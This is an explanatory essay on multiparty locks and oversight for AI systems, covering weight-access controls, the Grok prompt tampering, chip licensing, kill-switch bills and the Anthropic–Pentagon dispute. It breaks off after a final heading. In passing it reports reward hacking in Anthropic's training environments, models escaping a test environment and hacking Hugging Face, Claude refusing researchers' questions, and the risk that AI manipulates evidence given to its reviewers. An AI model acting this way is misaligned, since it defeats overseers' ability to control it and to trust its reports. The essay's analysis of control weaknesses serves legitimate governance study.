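*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, concentrates on the weights because a stolen copy would escape the company's monitoring and safeguards. Nobody can recall such a copy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends tracking versions of the weights, since someone might alter them without stealing them.

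An altered instruction causes damage inside the company's own system. If all running copies of the tax authority's AI use the same standing instructions, one edit affects every copy at once. The authority can restore the old text within minutes, but that does not undo the account freezes the new text caused.

Model weights and instructions also differ in size. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabits per second (both invented figures), copying the model would take more than nine days, which would give the security staff time to notice. An altered instruction may be a single sentence, so a speed limit offers no protection against it.

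### Anthropic's control on access to weights

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. Anthropic describes the second approval as peer review, so the approver is presumably a colleague. The company announced these protections in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits the company to maintaining or improving them, though the details may change.

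Anthropic claims only that two-party control makes it less likely that compromising one user account will expose the weights. Its 2025 security standard excluded "sophisticated insiders" from its scope, defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers the employees who use the two-party control. A second approval may still deter or expose one of them, but Anthropic did not offer it as a defence against two who work together.

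The control also matters less if many accounts can reach the weights without a new request. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, but it gave no figures.

Almost all of this is the company's own account. Anthropic says that outside auditors examined the first design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it hires specialists to attack its systems. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, but did not say how many there were. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's report on the risk of its models acting harmfully on their own, along with an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI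 systems. That review assessed an argument about how the models behave. To verify the two-party control, an outsider would have to compare the record of every access to the weights with the record of approvals, and try to get access without approval.

### The dual-authorisation control in the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) proposes stricter rules. Security level 5 (SL5), a term from a 2024 RAND report, means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government security specialists. The draft takes controls from a catalogue published by the American standards agency NIST and adds guidance for AI companies. Much of its advice on dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve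 an action, is NIST's general text.

| Matter | NIST's general text | Added for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Those the organisation chooses | Emphasis on the most sensitive models and the cryptographic keys that protect them |
| Approvers | Two authorised people | At least one custodian with the highest internal clearance, for operations on weights |
| Collusion | Consider rotating the duty | Nothing further |
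| Urgent action | Consider the risk of delay when safety requires an immediate response | Nothing further |
| Enforcement | A mechanism that requires both approvals | Split cryptographic knowledge or approval software |

The company decides which actions need two approvals. It could include changes to standing instructions, but these are easy to leave out because the draft focuses on models and keys.

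Custodians hold the highest of five internal clearance levels, which involves interviews with them and their references and intensive monitoring of their work. The control does not require either approver to understand the operation, whereas the Air Force requires each member of a pair to be able to detect a wrong act by the other.

Rotation helps most if the person making a request cannot choose who approves it. Suppose one employee has a corrupt friend among ten possible approvers. If the employee can choose the friend every time, the second approval gives no protection. If software picks an approver at random, nine requests in ten go to someone honest, who may ask questions. Rotation would help much less at a small company with two or three approvers.

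The warning about urgent action applies when someone has just put a harmful instruction into a system, because requiring two people to approve its removal prolongs the harm. A company could require two approvals for any new text but let one person on duty restore the last approved version. This would not be safe for every system, because a single employee could then cancel a legitimate emergency change. But the employee could only restore a version that two people had already approved.

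The drafters doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to stop foreign intelligence services, and leave open whether governments will have to help. Government help with vetting makes sense against foreign spies, but it is awkward for a lock on a government's own enforcement AI, because the government would have a say in choosing the people meant to restrain it.

No AI company seems to have announced adopting the standard. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on work that takes years, such as secure buildings and new chip features, so that companies have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, his former counterpart at Google DeepMind and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with the caveat that being named does not necessarily mean endorsement. Their help also does not show how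 many people must approve access to weights at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Grok's altered instructions

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok then repeatedly told users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else.

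VentureBeat reproduced part of xAI's subsequent statement, which said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had broken the company's internal policies. Whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's existing review process for changes to the instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change.

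The change needed no access to the weights, so a two-party lock on them would not have stopped it. It was the second such episode in about three months, after one in February that xAI also blamed on an unauthorised change (The Decoder, 2025). Engadget noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, so outsiders had only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised.

The remedies that xAI promised included two for the instructions themselves:

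- It would publish Grok's standing instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could read every change and comment on it.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review.

xAI carried out the first promise almost immediately. Newsday quoted from the published text, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Readers could now look for a political slant in the wording. But publication cannot block a change, and readers have to trust that the text on GitHub is the text that Grok is using. It also did not settle every question about Grok's behaviour. When Grok cast doubt on the historical consensus about the number of people killed in the Holocaust, The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible.

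The second promise is harder to judge, because a published instruction looks the same whether or not a second employee reviewed it. A company rule requiring review works only if employees follow it, and somebody at xAI had just ignored one. The extra checks would therefore be most convincing if the software running Grok refused to load any text that lacked two valid approvals.

A police force would probably not publish its surveillance system's instructions, because suspects could read them. It could instead give each version to a court in confidence. Like Grok's readers, the judges would need a way to confirm that the version they held was the one in use.

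### When approval becomes routine

A reviewer can also follow the procedure while checking very little. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests a day and spends three minutes on each, which takes five hours. If one request in a thousand is improper, the reviewer will see one about every two working weeks. A reviewer who approved every request unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and their record would look excellent until an improper request did serious harm.

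Anthropic had a related problem in 2026. Its models learn partly by practising tasks in reinforcement learning environments, and a badly built environment can reward cheating. By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and people decided what to do about each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

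In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of those in use for problems ranging from faulty configuration to opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. It has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic did not explain why the reviewers had dismissed the flags. They may have had too many to handle. The company also wants its monitors to be more precise, which suggests that some of the other flags were wrong, and reviewers who see many false alarms have a reason to expect the next one to be false.

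These reviewers were checking training material rather than requests for access to weights, which are probably rarer and have more obvious stakes. Their experience is more relevant to standing instructions and individual enforcement actions, which could reach an approver in large numbers. A company could test whether approvers are still reading by occasionally slipping in improper requests and counting how many they catch.

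Companies also use AI to cope with the volume of code changes. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude was helping its staff review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. By August 2026 it had automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they took effect. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting bored. But if two human approvers rely on the same AI-written summary, an error in it misleads both. In the same way, Bybit's signers all approved a transfer that their screens misdescribed.

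Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, the people judging those assessments should consider that an AI may have manipulated the evidence. An official approving an update to an AI system should be equally cautious if they have only that system's description of the update. At least one approver should read the original change, or have a tool from a different supplier describe it. For a change to the weights, the approver would still need independent test results.

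### Who can override the pair

When an AI company requires two employees to approve an operation, both answer to the same chief executive, as a missile crew answers to one commander, so the pair cannot restrain the chief executive. Executives can also shorten the list of operations that need two approvals, or tell the engineers who maintain the approval software to change it. If xAI's management had wanted Grok to give the answers it gave in May 2025, and two employees had approved the new prompt, the change would have been authorised.

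Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers. The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. These checks apply to broad decisions, and the policy does not give the trust a key that controls access to the model weights.

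To address the problem of a dangerous executive, the policy recommends that companies with AI that could automate the work of large research teams have controls restricting all employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on how staff may use the models. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders. These logs would restrain a chief executive only if someone he could not dismiss was able to read them and act on them.

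Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's published risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust had not used this power for the August report. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop the company. Anthropic also promises to show the full reports to at least 200 employees, who can then object or alert the board, and to protect staff who report breaches of the policy.

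A company could make the second approval independent by requiring it from someone it does not employ. Anthropic already requires partners that host its models to control access to the models, and the partners' staff answer to their own managers. But the partners guard the models on Anthropic's behalf, and this requirement does not give them a right to refuse what Anthropic decides to do.

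## Proposals for multiparty locks on AI chips

If the chips that run an AI system could not start without an outside body's consent, that body could stop the system from running. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) outlined such a scheme in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and cited permissive action links as a precedent. The group came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities and institutes. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects, large clusters of them are hard to hide, and few companies can make them.

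### A start switch with several owners

To prevent dangerous training runs, the proposal would have chips begin a large workload only after every designated party had signed it cryptographically. In a domestic scheme, those parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The same "votes" and "vetoes" could also cover risky inference (running a trained model).

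Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They say the scheme would make it harder for one reckless actor to go ahead alone, but could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They also point out that well-meant efforts to give many people a veto have often blocked useful projects, including projects that served the veto's own purpose.

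Requiring every party's signature maximizes the risk of deadlock. A threshold signature could let any three of five parties approve a workload, which would reduce that risk, but then no single party would have a veto. A court that is supposed to be able to stop a government's AI system needs a veto, so some risk of deadlock is unavoidable.

Sastry and colleagues describe permissive action links as requiring several authorised people to unlock a weapon, but this is true only if commanders have split the code. The Thor missiles, whose keys belonged to two governments, are a closer precedent for what they want.

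### From the chip's identity to the licence's expiry

Later papers on chip licensing give enough detail for a worked example. Suppose the tax authority wants to retrain its model on 1,000 chips, and a regulator, an auditor and a court must all agree.

1. The authority identifies the chips. Each one proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, modern AI processors can already do this.
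2. The authority describes the workload in a file that lists the program, the digital fingerprint of the model, the chips and the number of operations required.
3. The regulator, the auditor and the court examine the description, and each signs it or declines.
4. Protected hardware on each chip checks the three signatures and confirms that the program about to run matches the signed description. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a suitable component, a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which could enforce a set of rules on the chip.
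5. The chip receives a limited licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this as a temporary password for a fixed amount of work. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days.
6. The authority renews the licence or lets it run out. Without a new one, the chip shuts down or works at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that renewal requests could go through people instead of a network, so a chip could stay offline.

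The second step is probably the weakest. A fingerprint proves that the chips are running the program that the three bodies signed, but it doesn't show what the program will do. The bodies need details to judge that, and some of these may be trade secrets or personal data. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, but say that this needs more research.

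Inspectors could instead check afterwards what the chips were used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes showing that no forbidden training run happened, in part by proving which other runs did. This requires no advance approval, but it can only expose a violation, whereas a start lock could prevent one.

The length of the licence creates a smaller version of the always/never problem. With a 30-day licence, a court that withdrew its consent on the first day would wait a month for the chips to stop. An hourly licence would let the court stop them within an hour, but a fault in the court's computers would halt lawful work just as quickly.

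A licence that counts operations can also be saved up. If the authority ran its chips only half the time, the 30-day licence would last 60 days. A government that expected the court to turn against it could collect licences in advance, much as ICANN planned to produce nine months of signatures during the pandemic. An expiry date would prevent this, but each chip would then need a clock that its owner could not reset.

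A multiparty lock would also need to constrain the chip's producer. In a related proposal by Sastry and colleagues, a regulator renews each chip's licence, the producer administers the system, and new rules arrive through updates to the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. If the producer can issue an update that removes the signature check, it can override all three official keyholders, and so can any government that can legally give the producer orders. The lock would therefore need several approvals for its own updates as well as for the workloads.

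### Shareable execution control

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already suggested a reciprocal arrangement called shareable execution control. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's use. Critch and Krueger hoped that this would discourage races between developers and restrain those unusually willing to take risks.

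Their simplest version is a computer that runs a program only after several users enter passwords. Since hackers might defeat a purely cryptographic lock, they also suggested splitting a trained system into physical parts, with each institution keeping a part that the other needed.

Critch and Krueger left open how many parties should have to agree to a shutdown. They thought some systems might require full consensus, while others might let any one party give the command. Consensus would prevent one party from stopping the system on a whim, but it would also let a party misusing the system block the shutdown. Unilateral shutdown would give each party a veto, but Critch and Krueger warned that parties who often doubted the system might stop it so many times that it became useless.

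They also worried that if a society depended on an AI system, anyone who gained access to its shutdown mechanism could blackmail the society by threatening to use it. They wanted only highly secure and trustworthy institutions to have access, and thought it should probably be revocable if someone suspected abuse. But a president who could revoke a court's key on suspicion of abuse could remove the court's veto whenever it became inconvenient.

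Reciprocal control gives each side a reason to use its veto sparingly, because the other can retaliate. This suits two rival companies or two states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) expect major powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they list joint off-switches among the measures that could make this standoff more stable. Reciprocal control suits a court and an interior ministry much less well. The court has no comparable AI system to put at risk, and a ministry that could shut down the computers judges rely on would gain leverage over the judges.

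### Differences between a chip and a warhead

A lock on a warhead interferes with very little else, because nobody uses a warhead for ordinary work. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, says its processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and casino machines. Sastry and colleagues would control only high-end chips in data centres, leaving out consumer hardware and other small-scale computing. That would exempt most of Nvidia's examples, but a single data centre might still serve both a hospital and a police force.

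A chip cannot easily distinguish between the two customers, because the multiplications it performs to pick out opposition donors for an audit look the same as those that pick out careless bookkeepers. The signed description could help if it included a fingerprint of the tax authority's standing instructions, since an administrator could not then add a sentence about opposition donors without getting new signatures. But the president's staff could get much the same result by sending the system a list of donors labelled as high-risk taxpayers, because a list of cases is ordinary input. If the keyholders had to approve every input as well, they would again have to read a thousand requests a morning.

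The size of a workload is much easier to measure, which is one reason these proposals concentrate on large training runs. Enforcement uses little computing power by comparison. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If the authority read a million tax files a day, each 5,000 tokens long, the model would perform about 10²¹ operations a day. If the lock applied only to workloads above 10²⁶ operations, the authority would take more than 270 years to reach the limit.

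Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another form of control, in which a chip would need explicit authorisation to switch between training and inference. This could help stop a terrorist group from training a model on stolen chips. It would do little to stop a government from using a model it has already trained against its critics, because that requires only inference. A lock designed to prevent dangerous training would need substantial changes before it could restrain enforcement AI.

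Expiring licences have one advantage over permissive action links, which is that the chip locks again when its licence runs out. Without that feature, a single approval could let a surveillance model run for years, even if the government or the law changed.

If expiry reduces a system's capacity instead of stopping it, the operator would still decide how to use what was left. A tax authority running at a tenth of its normal speed could process 100,000 files a day, enough to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. Keyholders who want to limit abuse would do better to specify which tasks may continue than to slow everything down equally. Critch and Krueger's fear about surprise shutdowns also suggests that governments should avoid making vital services depend entirely on a system that someone else can stop.

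A government could also avoid the lock by continuing to use chips sold before it existed, which would lack the necessary hardware, or by buying unlocked chips abroad. Smuggling shows how hard it is to track chips, even for a powerful state. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that American authorities believe restricted chips worth billions of dollars have reached Chinese buyers through third parties.

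Hendrycks and colleagues answer that owners replace AI chips quickly, so the share with good security would rise over time. They do not claim perfect security, and regard these features as a supplement to export controls. This answer is fair if the aim is to make smuggling less rewarding, but it is less persuasive for enforcement AI, because a government needs only enough unlocked chips for one system. Sastry and colleagues add that each year better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so older or fewer chips might be enough.

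### The backdoor debate

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building remote off-switches and extensive tracking features into its chips, as heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports. Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also attacked American proposals to require such features. The company had an obvious commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

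Nvidia's main objection is that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole the means of operating it could disable computers worldwide at once. Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993. The government could read the encrypted messages using stored keys, and security researchers later found fundamental flaws in the design. According to Nvidia, the mere existence of the government's access also undermined users' confidence.

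Supporters of chip controls accept much of this. Sastry and colleagues, citing earlier work by the security researchers Anderson and Fuloria, warn that criminals or even a misaligned AI system could use a remote off-switch to attack the computers the switch was meant to make safe. They conclude that remote enforcement may be worthwhile only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

Nvidia's objection to secrecy is easier to meet. Its post condemns controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware that outsiders could examine. The design also aims to let developers prove claims about their work without revealing proprietary information. A published lock that the buyer knows about is not a secret backdoor, but it may still contain a flaw, and the buyer may have no choice about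 accepting the lock if every chip on the market has one.

The objection about single points of failure is harder to answer, because a lock can fail either by letting a chip run without permission or by stopping one that should be running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip, so that an attacker who wanted to run it without permission might have to defeat a great many of them. But if all the blocks wait for the same authorisation, an attacker can halt the whole chip by stopping that authorisation from arriving. Requiring several signatures similarly makes a false approval harder to obtain, but gives an attacker who wants to shut the system down several offices to target.

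Nvidia also rejects the comparison between a switch in a chip and the feature that lets owners disable a stolen phone remotely. Phone owners control that feature themselves, whereas Nvidia likens the chip switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The car dealer analogy fits most customers. But a lock on enforcement AI is meant to give control to someone other than the user, because a lock that the government could open alone would not restrain it.

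PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that engineers can fix flaws in software but not in a hard-wired control. A lock that nobody can alter may therefore keep a serious flaw for the life of the chip. Since some flaw is almost certain to turn up, a lock that accepts updates seems preferable, provided several independent bodies must approve each update.

### Working technology in 2026

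By the end of 2026, companies had implemented the parts of these schemes that identify and locate chips, but no multiparty start lock seems to be in commercial use. The designs with guarantee processors and security blocks are research proposals, and the security blocks are intended for future chip generations.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which returns a reply that proves its identity. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the signal cannot have travelled more than about 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A dishonest owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several servers gives a better estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres,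 which is usually enough to identify the country. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Nvidia now has its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, it can also verify cryptographically that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The system was optional at launch, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would become compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the system already covered more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia also planned physical inspections.

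Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software, Fleet Intelligence, cannot switch a chip off or change how it behaves. Nvidia chose this design partly to avoid accusations that it had built a backdoor. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, because a customer can rent it from another country. Fleet Intelligence could therefore help identify the chips, the first step of a multiparty lock, but it leaves all decisions about their use to the customer.

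### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), as introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. An August amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the period to a year. Another draft amendment filed with the committee defined "chip security mechanism" so broadly that regular audits at a customer's site would count. Neither amendment appears to require a lock that could stop a chip from working.

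The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Nvidia and other chip companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia's own tracking requirement has since weakened that argument.

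The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose agreement was needed approved attaching it to the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Both houses still have to pass the final package, and the president has to sign it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted in November that the administration had not endorsed the measure. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to accept almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending it contains.

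In the form Eastland describes, the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The version the committee passed in March would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could cover on-chip licences, but the act's purpose is to keep chips away from foreign adversaries. An American police force or tax authority would probably run its AI on chips that never left the United States, which the export requirement would not cover.

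## Company vetoes and government shutdown powers in the United States, 2026

Even without locks on chips, a company can withhold consent by refusing to supply its AI model for certain purposes, and a government can do so by ordering a company to switch its model off. Americans argued over both powers in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Legislators proposed emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most powerful AI systems but disagreed about whether officials or companies should control them.

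### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later fell out. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. As worded, these terms did not rule out surveillance of foreigners or weapons under a person's control.

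In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

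### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law at issue there concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. The judge found the designation did not meet this test. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. A permanent injunction still blocks that designation and related action by agencies.

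The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Hegseth's use of this law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The Pentagon had skipped the required advance notice, but the majority called this a harmless error. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

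Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and two days later the full court had not decided. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude until it does.

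### The government's case

In court, the Pentagon's argument was mainly about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Pentagon's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break the company's terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusal problems. But a commander needs to know before a battle whether equipment will work, which is the "always" half of the always/never problem.

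There is also a democratic argument for demanding "any lawful use". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the surveillance laws, but Anthropic's chief executive is unelected. President Truman did not want a lieutenant colonel to decide when to drop an atomic bomb, and he would probably have objected to a software company deciding too. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, a company with worse motives than Anthropic's might refuse to help defend an ally.

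This is a good argument against giving a company the last word, but a less convincing one for giving it to the Pentagon. The government's own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is lawful, and a secret surveillance programme may never come before a judge. The law may also permit a great deal. At the hypothetical tax authority, a contract for "any lawful use" would give the president the staff he lacked to audit opposition donors. Congress could settle the matter by legislating on both uses that Anthropic prohibited, which would leave the decision to elected officials without letting the official giving the orders decide alone.

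### Refusal as a second key

A refusal works as a second key only if the act cannot go ahead without the refuser's consent. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for surveillance.

If five companies can supply a suitable model, the government needs only one of them to agree, which is a 1-of-5 threshold. If each company independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. More competition among suppliers therefore weakens each supplier's veto. Britain's key to the Thor missiles was stronger because the United States could not replace the Royal Air Force with a more willing operator.

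Anthropic also seems to have had no way to lock the Pentagon out of the model once the Pentagon had it. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version, ClaudeGov. If Anthropic had no access to that version, it could not have switched it off when someone broke the terms, and might not have known about the breach. Its prohibitions would then have depended on the Pentagon keeping its word and on any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. The majority still thought that Anthropic could influence the model, because it had trained it and could in theory send updates.

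The Pentagon could also punish the refusal. The order to remove Anthropic's products came only eight days after the company's answer, and the designation threatened its business with other defence contractors as well. Other suppliers could see that they might also lose business if they refused.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that suppliers will act as a check. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* interprets the decision as covering suppliers that might deny or limit functions the government considers operationally necessary. Any useful lock would deny or limit such functions, so on this interpretation a company that kept a real key to the Pentagon's AI could be a supply-chain risk because it had the key. A court or legislature that held a key would need a statute that clearly protected that key from the same treatment.

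Anthropic's refusal turned a contract term into a public dispute, made the Pentagon replace a product it was using, and brought the government's reasons before judges. Like the American custodians at allied air bases, Anthropic could cause delay and alert others, but it could not stop a determined government.

### A shutdown without shutdown rules

While Anthropic was fighting the designation, another part of the government showed that it could already turn off the company's models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's article on the episode. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order shut the models down worldwide.

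The department had used export control law, which is designed to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Judges reviewing such an order would have little to measure it against, so they would find it hard to tell whether the government was responding to real danger or pressuring a company that was suing it.

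Legislators took up shutdown powers the following month in response to OpenAI's disclosure that experimental models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after the disclosure, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on the subject, described in *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák*, an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság.

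| | Lieu-Moran bill | Kennedy bill | Newsom order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the switch | The company, which must obey the homeland security secretary | The company | Undecided; state agencies must study how to encourage or require a switch |
| What triggers it | A "covered incident" that has already happened | The company's judgement | Undecided |
| What it shuts off | Anything from one user's account to a whole model | Advanced models sold in the United States | The most advanced models |
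| Who can review or reverse it | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Presumably the company | Undecided |
| Latest known position | In a House committee in late November | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September | Signed in September |

Kennedy tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a faster Senate procedure that a single objection can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The bill could still pass, but Kennedy would have to get floor time for it through the Senate's regular process.

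Lieu's prospects are better, though not good in the short term. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants the House to pass his bill before this Congress ends, and that his party has elected him to its fourth-ranking House post, starting in January.

### How the Lieu-Moran switch would work

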